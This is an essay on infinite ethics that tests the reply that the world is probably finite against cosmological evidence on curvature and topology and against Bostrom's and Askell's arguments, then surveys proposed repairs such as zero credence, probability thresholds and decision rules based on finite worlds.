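# "The world is probably finite" as a reply to infinite ethics

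## What does the reply say, and is the world probably finite?

Infinite ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies how to rank worlds and acts when infinitely many lives, or other bearers of value, may exist. Economics has a parallel literature on endless sequences of future generations. The problem has practical relevance because space is infinite in several mainstream models of the universe. Ordinary ways of adding up value fail in an infinite world, and some of the results are absurd. One natural reply is that the world is probably finite, so this failure need not trouble anybody.

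### How the trouble arises

An aggregative moral theory takes the value of a world to be roughly the sum of the values of its parts. Classical utilitarianism is a familiar example, in which the parts are pleasures and pains and the right act is the one that leaves the best balance of pleasure over pain. On such a theory, what happens to humans still affects the value of a finite world, however small a part of it they are. If a hundred thousand other planets had each suffered a holocaust, the one on Earth would still have added millions of destroyed lives to the total.

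The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives that example in *Infinite Ethics* (2011), then asks what happens when the total is infinite. He calls a world canonically infinite if, for some fixed, finite, positive amount ε, it contains infinitely many things worth at least ε each and infinitely many things worth −ε or less each. The threshold is needed because infinitely many goods can have a finite sum if they shrink fast enough, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on come to 1. If infinitely many happy lives are each worth more than some fixed positive minimum, their sum is infinite.

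Adding one happy life to such a world doesn't increase the number of happy lives. If the existing happy lives are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the new one can take number 1 while every other life moves up a place, and the new list uses exactly the same numbers as the old one. In cardinal arithmetic, the standard way of counting infinite collections, adding or removing any finite quantity leaves an infinite quantity the same size. The same is true of the infinite bad, and the difference between the two infinities is undefined. People can do only a finite amount of good or harm, so no act changes either total, and all acts come out morally on a par. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis. On such a theory, ending world hunger and causing a famine are equally good options. Average utilitarianism has the same problem, and so do views that give extra weight to the worst off. In mixed views,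 which balance well-being against rights and duties, the well-being part no longer favors any act over another.

A cleverer way of adding up value does not obviously help. Amanda Askell's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), discusses a case from the philosopher James Cain. Infinitely many immortal people stand at fixed places in space. A sphere appears and grows by a foot in diameter every year. Everyone inside it suffers and everyone outside it is happy. On any date, finitely many people are suffering and infinitely many are happy, so adding up date by date gives an infinitely good total. But each person is happy for a finite time and then miserable forever, so adding up life by life gives an infinitely bad total, whereas in a finite world the two methods always agree.

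Askell therefore starts from something weaker than a sum, the Pareto principle. Under this principle, if two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in the first while nobody is worse off, the first is better. She proves that this principle and three other plausible axioms together imply that a great many pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable, meaning that neither world is at least as good as the other.

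### The reply, and three claims that go under its name

Stating the reply requires two terms from decision theory. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by that outcome's probability. Suppose a clinic can either save 8 people for certain or try a treatment. Its credence is 0.2 that the treatment would save 50 people and 0.8 that it would save nobody. The treatment has an expected value of 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 0 = 10 lives, which is higher than the expected value of saving 8 people for certain.

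The reply then runs as follows:

1. The paradoxes arise only if the world contains infinitely many bearers of value.
2. The world is probably finite.
3. So in practice the paradoxes can be ignored.

Bostrom and Askell both deny that we can ignore infinite ethics just because the world is probably finite. They hold that even a small credence in an infinite world raises the same problems. But premise 2 needs checking first, and people who assert it mean different things by it.

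- **The whole universe is finite.** This is the literal reading. Some physicists hold it for reasons that have nothing to do with ethics: Khlopov, Krasnov and Novák (2026), in *New results concerning the curvature of the Universe*, argue on theoretical grounds that space is closed, which would make its volume finite.
- **The affectable universe is finite.** The affectable universe is the part of the world that our acts can causally influence. Anders Sandberg and David Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, defend this claim and allow that the universe as a whole may be infinite.
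- **Infinite worlds are impossible.** Aristotle denied that any actual infinity exists. In the current debate Vasco Grilo argues for a credence of exactly zero.

The third claim entails the other two, and the second can be true when the first is false. People who give the reply in its everyday form tend to switch between the three. Manheim comes close to the everyday form in a comment under his post *The Upper Limit of Value* (2021), where he says that infinite value depends on "specific factual and improbable claims", so decision theories built for finite cases should suffice.

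### Is the whole universe finite?

Standard cosmology assumes that, on large scales, space is alike everywhere and in every direction, which leaves three possible geometries. Positively curved space resembles the surface of a ball, but with one more dimension, so it has a finite volume and no edge. Flat space follows Euclidean geometry, and negatively curved space resembles a saddle at every point. Flat and negatively curved spaces are infinite in their simplest forms, but both can also be finite, so finding that space has either geometry would not show that it is infinite.

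Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, call this a long-standing misconception. Curvature is a local property, separate from topology, which is how space connects as a whole. Einstein's equations barely constrain topology. In some video games, a character who leaves the screen on the right comes back on the left, so the screen is flat but finite. A three-dimensional space can do the same in all three directions. Mathematicians have found 18 topologies for flat space, some of them finite, and infinitely many for negatively curved space. Positive curvature would therefore prove that space is finite, but zero or negative curvature would not settle the question without a further assumption about topology. Askell notes the exception in a footnote.

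Cosmologists express the curvature of space as a number, Ω_K. By convention, it is zero if space is flat, negative if space is positively curved (closed), and positive if space is negatively curved (open). The strongest support for a finite universe came from the Planck satellite's data on the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the early universe. On their own, these data favoured a closed space. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) treats Planck as the historical outlier and links its result to a known anomaly in the data, which a closed geometry partly mimics.

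More recent measurements lean the other way, toward an open universe. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies and uses a characteristic spacing between them as a ruler. In *It's All 0k*, Chen and Zaldarriaga (2025) discuss the DESI collaboration's result from combining its data with the microwave background, Ω_K = 0.0023 ± 0.0011, which is about two standard errors from flat on the open side. In *Inflation, Open Universes, and Dark Energy*, Chudaykin, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) added more data and got 0.0030 ± 0.0011. If space were flat, chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero less than once in a hundred tries.

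There are reasons not to rely on this result. The same team's figure drops to 0.0017 ± 0.0013 if dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, changes over time. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) reports that a different statistical treatment of the microwave data also shrinks the effect. The DESI collaboration's own *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) describes its constraints as consistent with flatness.

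Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, tried to avoid both problems by using only supernovae and relative expansion rates, without microwave data or a particular model of dark energy. They also found a mild lean towards open space, with curvature values between 0.22 and 0.33. Those values are about a hundred times larger than the combined fits allow, so their sign is more interesting than their size. The lean weakened when they dropped the nearer supernovae, and for one of the three supernova samples the central value moved to the closed side.

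None of this supports a finite universe, but it does not exclude one either, as a worked example shows. The radius of curvature is

R = (c/H₀) / √|Ω_K|

where c is the speed of light and H₀ the present expansion rate. The ratio c/H₀ is about 14.45 billion light years. Suppose that space is closed and Ω_K = −0.001. The square root of 0.001 is about 0.0316, so R is about 457 billion light years. A closed space of this kind has a volume of 2π²R³. The observable universe is a ball 46.5 billion light years in radius, and the closed space is roughly 4,500 times as large. That is a very big world with a finite volume.

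Whether this value is permitted depends on which current limit is used. The table shows how many standard errors separate each measurement from three candidate universes. The first row uses an older joint limit from Planck and galaxy surveys, quoted in *Testing a Sign-Switch Cosmological Model with Curvature* (2026). The second uses the microwave-only result from *SPT-3G D1* (2025), a South Pole Telescope study.

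| Measurement | Ω_K | Exactly flat (0) | Closed (−0.0001) | Closed (−0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Planck and galaxy limit | 0.0007 ± 0.0019 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Microwave background only, *SPT-3G D1* | −0.0085 ± 0.0048 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Chudaykin and colleagues, constant dark energy | 0.0030 ± 0.0011 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Chudaykin and colleagues, changing dark energy | 0.0017 ± 0.0013 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

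So −0.001 is well within the first two limits, marginal on the fourth, and hard to reconcile with the third. A finitist can propose a weaker curvature instead. At Ω_K = −0.0001 the radius is about 1,450 billion light years and the volume some 140,000 times that of the observable universe, which is still finite. In every row of the table, that curvature differs from exact flatness by at most a tenth of a standard error. Better instruments will not change this, because every measurement has some error and there is always a closed space too large for it to detect. Measurement can set a minimum size for space, but it cannot show that space is exactly flat. It could show that space is open, if further data strengthen the present evidence in that direction. The finitist would then have to rely on topology alone.

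Searches for a finite topology have found nothing so far. If space wraps around, light can reach us by more than one route, and we have "clones", repeated images of our own location. The microwave background reaches us from a sphere centred on us, and each clone has a matching sphere. If the nearest clone is closer than the diameter of our sphere, the two spheres intersect, and the same circle of hot and cold spots appears in two parts of the sky. Teams looked for matching circles in data from Planck and its predecessor WMAP and found none. According to Copi and colleagues, this puts our nearest clone more than 0.985 times the diameter away, or roughly 88 billion light years, with slightly stronger limits for a few topologies.

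The null result rules out less than it seems to. The search for circles can detect only loops that pass through our own location, and in some spaces the shortest loop elsewhere can be six times shorter than the shortest one through us. The Planck team's more elaborate statistical test covered only two topologies. Copi and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever find out whether space wraps around on a scale far beyond the visible region.

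Because the measurements are so inconclusive, we have to rely mostly on theory to judge whether the universe is finite. The leading theory of the early universe is inflation, a brief period of exponential expansion. Inflation would have stretched space until any curvature became hard to see, which explains why the universe looks flat and why its flatness is little evidence of its total size. In many versions, inflation ends in some pockets of space, including ours, but the space between them keeps expanding and producing new pockets forever. Askell regards this "eternal inflation" as perhaps the strongest evidence for an infinite universe, since it produces infinitely many pockets, each infinite as seen from inside.

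New data could weaken this argument without helping the finitist much. Chen and Zaldarriaga point out that a confirmed negative curvature above 0.0001 would rule out one main form of eternal inflation. It would not rule out the form in which our universe began as a bubble, and such a bubble is an infinite open space. Positive curvature would be hard to reconcile with inflation at all.

The finitist's best theoretical support probably comes from quantum cosmology, which studies how a universe might begin, though this work is respectable physics that is still far from showing that the world is finite. Copi and colleagues think it very plausible, given current ideas about quantum gravity, that the universe started with a non-trivial topology, and later expansion would not have changed it. Chudaykin and colleagues discuss compact universes, which are finite even though they are flat or open,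 as a speculative alternative to the infinite bubble.

Some physicists object to infinities in nature on principle. Sandberg and Manheim cite William Stoeger, George Ellis and U. Kirchner, who complained that the infinite ensembles of universes proposed by the physicist Max Tegmark are unreachable and that no observation could refute them. The complaint is fair, because nobody will ever count infinitely many galaxies, and the belief that they exist assumes that all of space has the uniformity astronomers have checked only in the region they can observe. The step from infinite space to infinitely many people relies on the same extrapolation. This weakens Bostrom's statement that the world is "probably infinite" more than it weakens the position of Askell, who mainly says that current evidence is compatible with an infinite world and gives reasons to take it seriously. But it weakens "probably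 finite" equally, since that is also a claim about regions nobody can observe.

Finite space would not be enough for the reply, because the world might still be infinite in time. Sandberg and Manheim mention Boltzmann brains, conscious brains that form by random fluctuation long after the stars are gone. An endless future could contain infinitely many of them, even in a closed universe. Whether they would matter morally is disputed, but defending the literal version of premise 2 requires ruling them out too, and measurements of curvature do not do that.

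On this evidence, it is hard to justify being much more than 50% confident that the world is finite. It may also be hard to justify Bostrom's confidence that the world is infinite.

### Is the part we can affect finite?

The second claim is much better supported. Sandberg and Manheim argue that a decision should be judged by the difference it makes, and that physics limits this difference. The first limit is distance. Nothing travels faster than light, and because the expansion of space is accelerating, a signal sent today will never reach the more distant galaxies. They put the boundary, called the cosmological event horizon, at 14.5 billion light years. A ball of that radius holds about 3% of the volume of the observable universe.

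The second limit is time. On current theories matter eventually decays and usable energy runs out, so valuable activity must end at some point.

The third limit is information. A region of given size and energy can store only so many bits. Sandberg and Manheim calculate a maximum of 8.3 × 10¹²¹ bits for the reachable universe. A finite number of bits can distinguish only finitely many states, so when the available states are ranked by value, the best is only finitely many steps above the worst.

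They extend the point to people who say that some things are infinitely valuable. Suppose someone holds that one human life outweighs any number of blueberries. If the reachable universe has room for at most M blueberries, then valuing a life at M + 1 blueberries reproduces every choice this person would make, without using infinite values.

The event horizon exists only if dark energy continues to behave roughly as it does now, with w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, staying below −1/3. In 2021 Sandberg and Manheim cited a measured value of −0.98 ± 0.06 and said there was no evidence either way on whether w changes. Chudaykin and colleagues have since found that a changing w fits the data better than a constant one, at about three standard errors, with a present value near −0.84. Their formula is fitted to past data and is not a forecast, but if it were extrapolated, w would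 cross −1/3 before the universe had doubled in size. Even without a horizon, the region that anyone has settled by any given date is finite, and the decay of matter would still bring activity to an end. For our influence to grow without limit, several separate parts of current physics would all have to be wrong. Askell is less sure, since under eternal inflation the region that our acts can affect may itself contain infinitely many people.

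A larger problem is that this version amends the moral theory. Standard aggregative theories add up value over the entire cosmos, including the parts that nobody can reach. Sandberg and Manheim avoid the paradoxes by counting only what an act changes, and they could do that whether or not the world is finite.

They also acknowledge that the physics does not let them refute Bostrom's arguments absolutely, and they think it reasonable to give "a very small but non-zero" probability to laws of physics that allow infinities. In their conclusion, they accept that for anyone who maximises expected value, any chance that the argument is mistaken makes the expected value infinite and outweighs every finite difference, much as the chance of heaven does in Pascal's wager. Manheim says in his comment that such possibilities have "minimal to no impact" in practice, which is hard to reconcile with that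 conclusion.

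## Why would a small chance of an infinite world matter?

Sandberg and Manheim's concession about expected value resembles an argument that Bostrom makes briefly near the start of his paper. Askell reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument.

### Bostrom's argument from expected value

Bostrom divides standard aggregative consequentialism into four rules. One specifies which things are good or bad, and by how much. Changing that rule doesn't help, because anything that plausibly has value will occur infinitely often in a canonically infinite world. The other three are formal, and each has a default setting:

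- **Domain:** count everything in the cosmos.
- **Aggregation:** add up the values with ordinary cardinal arithmetic.
- **Selection:** choose an act for which the expected value of the world is highest.

Let p be an agent's credence that the world is canonically infinite. The expected value of any act is then

p × (value if infinite) + (1 − p) × (value if finite)

Suppose that p is one in a million and that the agent can save 1,000 lives, each worth one unit. If the world is finite, saving them makes it better by 1,000, so the finite term rises by 0.999999 × 1,000 = 999.999. This is only 0.001 less than if the world were certain to be finite. Someone who thinks the world is probably finite would like to end the calculation there.

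But the infinite term is still in the sum. If the infinite world contains only good things, its value is ∞ with or without the rescue, and a millionth of ∞ is still ∞. Adding the finite term makes no difference, so both acts have an expected value of ∞.

A canonically infinite world is even harder to evaluate, because it also contains infinitely many bad things. If it has infinitely many items worth +k and infinitely many worth −k, its total depends on how they are grouped. Grouping them as (k + k − k) + (k + k − k) + … makes each bracket k and the total ∞, while grouping them as (k − k − k) + (k − k − k) + … makes each bracket −k and the total −∞. Both groupings use infinitely many items of each kind, so the world has no definite net value. A millionth of an undefined quantity is undefined, and so is any sum that includes it. The expected values of saving the thousand people, ignoring them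 and killing them are therefore all undefined, and the selection rule can't choose between them.

The result would be the same if the probability were one in a trillion instead of one in a million. When the stakes are finite, a small probability makes an outcome matter less: a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth a thousandth of a life. But multiplying an infinite or undefined value by a small positive probability leaves it infinite or undefined. The infinite term disappears only if the probability of an infinite world is exactly zero, and "probably finite" doesn't imply that.

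Under the default rules, we can't cancel the infinite background from both sides and compare what is left, because ∞ − ∞ has no value. Cancelling it is sensible, since the background is there whatever we do and the rescue saves 1,000 lives in either kind of world. Subtracting the background first means counting only what an act changes, which is Sandberg and Manheim's amendment to the theory.

Ranking infinite worlds doesn't solve the problem either. Most people would agree that a world in which everybody has two units of well-being is better than one in which the same people have one unit each, but this ranking doesn't measure how much better the first world is. Bostrom considers a choice between an act that guarantees a middling infinite world and an act that might lead to a better or worse one. We can't tell from the ranking alone how likely the better world must be for the gamble to be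 worth taking. He argues that even if every finite world had a precise numerical value, "vicious gaps" would open in the calculation whenever we gave some probability to a world without such a value.

The argument resembles Pascal's wager, which a person can reject by saying that they don't value heaven infinitely. But someone who takes the value of a world to be the sum of the values of its parts can't reject this argument in the same way, because the infinite value of an infinite world follows from adding up those values.

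The finitist also can't dismiss the infinite case as exotic. Bostrom allows that some people would reject a moral theory that gives a perverse answer in any conceivable case, while others ask only for sensible advice in the situations we are most likely to meet. The default theory fails even the second test, because we are uncertain about the size of the cosmos in every decision we make, including whether to pull a drowning child out of a pond.

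So the argument works only against people who accept all three default rules. Someone who rejects one of them, or who thinks we should rescue people out of duty and never adds up the value of the cosmos, can agree with every step and act as before. The argument also doesn't show that we may do as we please. Bostrom treats paralysis as an absurd result that refutes the default theory.

### Askell's argument from incomparable worlds

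Askell makes a different argument, which doesn't rely on infinite expected values. In *Amanda Askell on tackling the ethics of infinity*, a podcast episode by Wiblin and Harris (2018), she said that the classic paralysis is not a major problem for anyone who accepts the Pareto principle. By that principle, saving a thousand people while harming nobody makes even an infinite world better, whatever happens to the total. She would happily give up summing the total and treating all infinite sums as equal. If infinitely many people are happy and half of them lose their happiness, the sum is still infinite, but the world has surely become worse.

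Her problem concerns worlds in which infinitely many people do better and infinitely many others do worse. She starts from four axioms:

- **Pareto.** Making some people better off and nobody worse off makes a world better.
- **Transitivity.** If one world is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- **The Permutation Principle.** For any pair of worlds, there is another pair exactly like it except that different people fill the roles, under any one-to-one reassignment.
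- **Qualitativeness.** If two pairs of worlds are exactly alike apart from who fills the roles, then the same ranking holds within both pairs. It can't matter that a particular happy person is Barack Obama and not somebody exactly like him.

The four conflict, although each looks harmless. To see how, suppose the people in an infinite population are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world O, the odd-numbered people are happy and the even-numbered people have neutral lives. In world E, it is the other way round. Now suppose that O is at least as good as E.

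By the Permutation Principle there is a duplicate pair, O\* and E\*, in which the multiples of four take the places of the odd-numbered people and everybody else takes the places of the even-numbered people. Only the multiples of four are happy in O\*, and everybody else is happy in E\*. Then:

1. O is at least as good as E, by assumption.
2. E is better than O\*, by Pareto. The multiples of four are happy in both, but 2, 6, 10 and so on are happy only in E.
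3. O\* is at least as good as E\*, by qualitativeness.
4. E\* is better than O, by Pareto. The odd-numbered people are happy in both, but 2, 6, 10 and so on are happy only in E\*.

Transitivity then implies that O is better than itself, which is impossible, so O is not at least as good as E. The same argument with odd and even swapped shows that E is not at least as good as O, so the two worlds are incomparable. The reassignment step would fail in a finite population, because a quarter of the people cannot fill the places of half of them.

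Askell proves the same result for a large class of pairs, including worlds with different populations, and argues that it covers nearly all infinite worlds. She compares the matter to a game in which two players flip coins for infinitely many rounds, and a player wins a round by getting heads against tails. For one infinite world to beat another by Pareto is like one player never losing a round. Anyone who keeps the four axioms must therefore give up a fifth, that comparable infinite worlds are not incredibly rare. (The online essay *Why I am happy to reject the possibility of infinite worlds* favors a different way out, which its title states.)

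### Curing fifty people

Finitists don't need to worry about any of this if we can set the incomparable worlds aside when deciding what to do, but Askell argues in the last part of her thesis that we can't. Her argument is about subjective permissibility, meaning what an agent may do given the information they have.

An agent can cure 50 people or leave them sick. Her credence is 0.9 that the world is finite, in which case the cure raises each patient's well-being from 0 to 1 and has no other effect. Her credence is 0.1 that the world is infinite, in which case the cure still helps the patients, but its effects also continue through the future, making infinitely many people better off and infinitely many others worse off.

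Adding the expected gains person by person gives no answer. Each member of one infinite group stands to gain 0.1 and each member of the other stands to lose 0.1, so the total depends on the order in which we add. Still, it seems obvious that she should cure the patients. Askell asks whether any moral principle can support that verdict, and tests it against a further principle of her own.

She calls this principle No Infinite Risks. Suppose an agent has nonzero credence that act A would leave infinitely many people worse off by some finite amount than act B would, and zero credence that B would leave infinitely many people worse off than A would. Then A is impermissible, and if A and B are the only options, B is permissible. Gains and losses to finitely many people make no difference.

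Act a is curing the patients, and act b is leaving them sick. Groups 1, 2 and 3 each contain infinitely many people. A version of the Permutation Principle for acts gives a duplicate pair, c and d, in which the same 50 patients are at stake but the members of the infinite groups have swapped roles.

| Act | 50 patients, if finite (0.9) | Group 1, if infinite (0.1) | Group 2, if infinite (0.1) | Group 3, if infinite (0.1) |
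|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: cure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b: leave sick | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c: duplicate of a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d: duplicate of b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Now suppose that curing the patients is required, so that a is permissible and b is not. Taking the acts two at a time:

1. Between a and b, only a is permissible, by assumption.
2. Between b and c, only b is permissible. Group 2 is worse off under c, and no infinite group is worse off under b.
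3. Between c and d, only c is permissible, because this choice is an exact duplicate of the choice between a and b.
4. Between d and a, only d is permissible. Group 2 is worse off under a, and no infinite group is worse off under d.

So a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a, which violates transitivity for permissible acts. If we assume instead that leaving the patients sick is required, we can construct a similar cycle. The agent's two options must therefore have the same status, so if either is permissible, she may leave the patients sick. The same holds if act b is torturing 50 people who would otherwise have been happy. Askell calls this "a kind of moral nihilism".

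The derivation has a small gap. Her transitivity principle covers three acts. If a beats b and b beats c, then a is permissible when the alternative is c. With four acts, the derivation needs a slightly stronger version, on which c is also impermissible in that choice. This stronger version is natural, and rejecting it would not help much, because each of the four acts would still lose to another if all four were available.

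None of the steps depended on the chance being 0.1. No Infinite Risks depends only on whether a credence is above zero, so the cycle is the same if the chance of an infinite world is one in a trillion. Askell writes in her first footnote that the implications matter even for someone nearly certain that the universe contains finitely many people.

Her argument also applies to people whom Bostrom's does not, because it works whether curing the patients is supposed to be required by the expected benefit, by a duty to relieve suffering nearby, or because a kind person would do it. Changing the theory of choice may not avoid the problem either. In *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, Hong and Russell (2024) describe a related conflict between Pareto and the principle that an act sure to turn out better is better, and find that it affects many decision theories besides expected value theory.

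### What a finitist can say in reply

One reply is that Askell has not shown that all real decisions are like this one. She proves the result for the cure but only sketches a generalization. The sketch covers agents who consider finitely many possible states of the world, all of them finite except one in which the outcomes are incomparable. She leaves open what happens if the agent also gives some credence to states in which one act is plainly better for infinitely many people, as real agents probably do. In the interview with Wiblin, she called this part of the work an incomplete project.

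Her case also depends on the cure affecting infinitely many people. If our acts have only finite effects, the rest of the world is the same whatever we do, and Askell agrees that we can then rank all the outcomes of our acts. Bostrom's argument, by contrast, needs only an infinite background that nobody can affect. The claim that the affectable universe is finite is therefore a more relevant answer to Askell than the claim that the whole universe is. But to block the cycle completely, the finitist would have to be certain that the affectable universe is finite.

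A finitist could instead reject one of the principles, as anyone else could. Askell argues that each rejection is expensive:

- Without transitivity, it is wrong to leave the patients sick when the alternative is a, and wrong to cure them when the alternative is d. Some philosophers do think that reasons shift with the options in this way, but they then owe an account of what to do when the options form a circle.
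- Without qualitativeness, an act can be wrong because of who in particular it affects, even if everything else about the case is the same.
- The Permutation Principle is open to metaphysical doubts. Perhaps no human could have filled the role of a hamster. But restricting the principle to reassignments that are possible still leaves many worlds incomparable.

The most attractive reply builds on the claim that infinite worlds are incomparable. In a blog post, the economist Tyler Cowen (2018) argues that if the infinite scenarios give us no reason to prefer any option over another, we should choose based on the finite scenarios. This would vindicate ordinary ethics even if the world were probably infinite, since it requires only some chance that the world is finite.

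Askell replies to this kind of proposal in a footnote, writing that her puzzle also applies to principles that require us to act as if we had credence zero in every state with incomparable outcomes. In the table, the infinite outcomes of a and b are incomparable, so an agent choosing between them ignores those outcomes and cures the patients. But the infinite outcomes of b and c are comparable, because group 2 does better under b and no infinite group does worse. Cowen's rule therefore gives the agent no reason to ignore the infinite world when choosing between b and c, and the cycle remains.

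The finitist can avoid the cycle by ignoring infinite worlds in every choice, including the ones where they are comparable. Then a and c both beat b and d, so there is no cycle. The problem is No Infinite Risks. In the interview with Wiblin, Askell objected to this policy with a case in which one act will certainly make a man called Bob's life slightly better, but not helping him will make infinitely many people better off if the world is infinite. An agent who ignores infinite worlds helps Bob anyway, and would do the same if the other option were a chance of rescuing infinitely many people from hell.

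This is a strong case when the chance is considerable. It is much weaker when the chance is one in a trillion, but No Infinite Risks treats both chances alike. Askell's other defense of the principle has the same limitation. She imagines that the only way to prevent a mass shooting is to steal the key to a gun cabinet, and concludes that duties such as not stealing give way when enough is at stake. But in her example you know what the gunman intends, so it shows that high stakes can override a duty, but not that a minute chance of high stakes can.

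In steps 2 and 4 of the cycle, No Infinite Risks prohibits the act that would cure 50 people if the world is finite. When the credence in an infinite world is very low, this prohibition looks like fanaticism, the error of letting a tiny probability of infinite value outweigh any sure finite value. Askell treats fanaticism as a separate problem that arises when infinite outcomes are comparable. But they are comparable in just these two steps, so her puzzle does rely on a seemingly fanatical judgment.

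A finitist could therefore accept No Infinite Risks only for chances above some threshold. The cycle would then disappear for credences below the threshold. At Askell's figure of 0.1 it would probably remain, since few people would call one chance in ten negligible. For this reply to work, the finitist would have to be almost certain that our acts can affect only finitely many people, rather than just think it probable. That is at least the better supported of the claims about finitude.

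## Can the reply be repaired?

If the world is only "probably finite", we still have some credence that it is infinite, and Bostrom's and Askell's arguments require only some credence. A finitist who wants to keep the conclusion has to add a premise. The simplest is that an infinite world gets zero credence.

### Give infinite worlds a credence of zero

Vasco Grilo defends this course. Every instrument has a smallest difference it can detect and a largest value it can register, so nobody can measure a quantity as exactly zero or as infinite. Grilo regards the zeros and infinities in physicists' equations as placeholders for very small and very large numbers. The laws of physics would fit the data just as well if a small enough positive number replaced every zero. He also finds it hard to see how any of Askell's axioms could be false, and he can keep them all if infinite worlds are impossible.

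Grilo's point about measurement establishes less than he needs. By Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising credences, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. We would expect the same observations in an infinite universe as in a large enough finite one, so someone who starts with even odds between them will still have even odds after any amount of data. Someone can end with zero credence in an infinite universe only by starting with zero. Grilo comes close to accepting this in the discussion under his essay, where he compares his rejection of infinity to adopting an axiom or a rule of chess. But whether space goes on forever is a question about the world, and a convention can't answer it.

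Many philosophers think it is a mistake to start at zero. They accept a principle known as regularity, on which only impossible propositions deserve a credence of zero. Bostrom cites David Lewis for the stronger claim that we could not give zero to a coherent possibility even if we tried. One argument for regularity is that zero is permanent: Bayes's rule multiplies the old credence by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Another concerns choice. Suppose two acts have the same results in every finite world, but in an infinite world one of them also rescues infinitely many people from torment. An agent with zero credence in infinite worlds has no reason to prefer it. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that standard versions of expected utility theory violate dominance in this way when a possible state has probability zero. (Dominance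 is the principle that an act which is never worse and sometimes better is the better act.)

But regularity has the well-known difficulty that a possible event can have probability zero. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a line, the probability that it lands on any given point is zero, yet it lands on one of them. This gives Grilo his best case. If we spread our credence smoothly over all the possible curvatures of space, exact flatness is a single point and gets probability zero.

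But negative curvature is a whole range of values, and a negatively curved space is also infinite in its simplest form. If we treat each measurement in the first section as a bell curve and favor no value in advance, the microwave-only result gives about a 4% chance that space is negatively curved, and the result from Chudaykin and colleagues that assumes constant dark energy gives 99.7%. Grilo would therefore also have to give zero credence to every infinite topology, and nothing about smooth distributions supports that. We also don't have to spread our credence smoothly. Someone who thinks exact flatness is an especially simple hypothesis can give it a nonzero credence.

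A more modest version of the view allows infinity only as a limit. A commenter on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *On infinite ethics* argues that physicists use infinite sets only where limits define them, and that ethicists should do the same. This would exclude a completed infinity of galaxies but not an endless future with one more happy person each day, since the total grows without bound but is finite at any date. An agent who has to compare two such futures as wholes still faces the original problem.

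### Ignore small probabilities, or ignore infinities

A finitist could instead admit some credence that the world is infinite, but disregard it. People often disregard small risks, and Bostrom agrees that this is often good practical advice. But he points out that it is also common sense to consider the stakes. We can safely ignore a possibility only when its probability multiplied by its value is small, and the product can't be small if the value is infinite.

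It is also hard to say how small a probability must be before we may ignore it. Bostrom observes that we reasonably think an infinite world more probable than a core melt at any particular nuclear reactor, so a threshold that excluded infinite worlds would also exclude reactor accidents. This objection seems decisive against ignoring the chance that the universe is infinite, because the cosmological evidence leaves that chance substantial. It has less force against ignoring only the chance that *our acts* affect infinitely many lives, which could well be smaller than the chance of a core melt.

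Sandberg and Manheim try to find a non-arbitrary threshold below which probabilities can be ignored. They imagine a man who gives up a guaranteed dollar for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of $100 billion. If his credence is that low, a bank statement, newspaper reports and the word of everyone he knows would not be enough to convince him that he had won. They think it is absurd to choose an outcome that you could never come to believe had happened. The universe can supply only a finite amount of evidence, so there is some probability below which no evidence could persuade anyone. They propose to ignore everything below it.

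The trouble is that this threshold is extremely low. They put the strongest possible evidence at odds of roughly e to the power of 10¹²³ to one. A credence of one in a trillion that physics permits infinite influence is far above the threshold, so the rule would leave it in the calculation.

Higher thresholds have their own problems. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) lists four problems with excluding improbable states from a decision. First, the verdict depends on how we describe the world. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and the chance of infinite influence is three in a million. That chance counts if we describe it as one possibility, but not if we divide it into four equally likely routes, each with a chance of 0.75 in a million. Second, the agent doesn't care whether a risk below the threshold is small or far smaller. Third, the agent doesn't care whether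 the outcome of such a risk is bad or far worse. Fourth, the agent will refuse every bet on an excluded state, however good the odds.

Bostrom also considers ignoring infinite outcomes whatever their probability, a rule he calls "infinity shades". The agent maximizes expected value as usual but leaves out every world that contains infinite value. This rule needs no probability threshold, and it would match most of our moral intuitions, which developed in situations where infinite values never came up.

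His counterexample is a research council that has to choose between two groups of physicists. The Oxford group wants to study a theory on which the world is canonically infinite, and the Cambridge group a theory on which it is finite. Funding a true theory does more good than funding a false one, and on ordinary grounds the Oxford application is slightly stronger. But a council wearing infinity shades ignores all the worlds in which the Oxford theory is true, so it would fund Cambridge even if it were 99% confident that the world is infinite.

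This case is damaging because it is so ordinary. The council makes a bad decision about a grant even though nobody involved can rescue infinitely many people.

### Decide by the finite case

Infinity shades throw away information that an agent sometimes needs. Cowen's rule is gentler, since an agent who follows it turns to the finite worlds only when the infinite ones give no guidance. Bostrom's more detailed version, the extended decision rule, has two steps:

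1. For each act, take the probability that the world contains infinite good and at most finite bad, and subtract the probability that it contains infinite bad and at most finite good. Keep the acts for which the difference is greatest.
2. If more than one act is left, choose the one with the highest expected value on the assumption that the world is finite.

Suppose an agent is 99.9999% sure that the world is canonically infinite and has to choose between feeding the starving and committing genocide. A canonically infinite world contains infinite good and infinite bad, so it doesn't count in step 1, and the two acts tie. In step 2 the agent considers only the remaining one-in-a-million chance of a finite world, where feeding people is plainly better.

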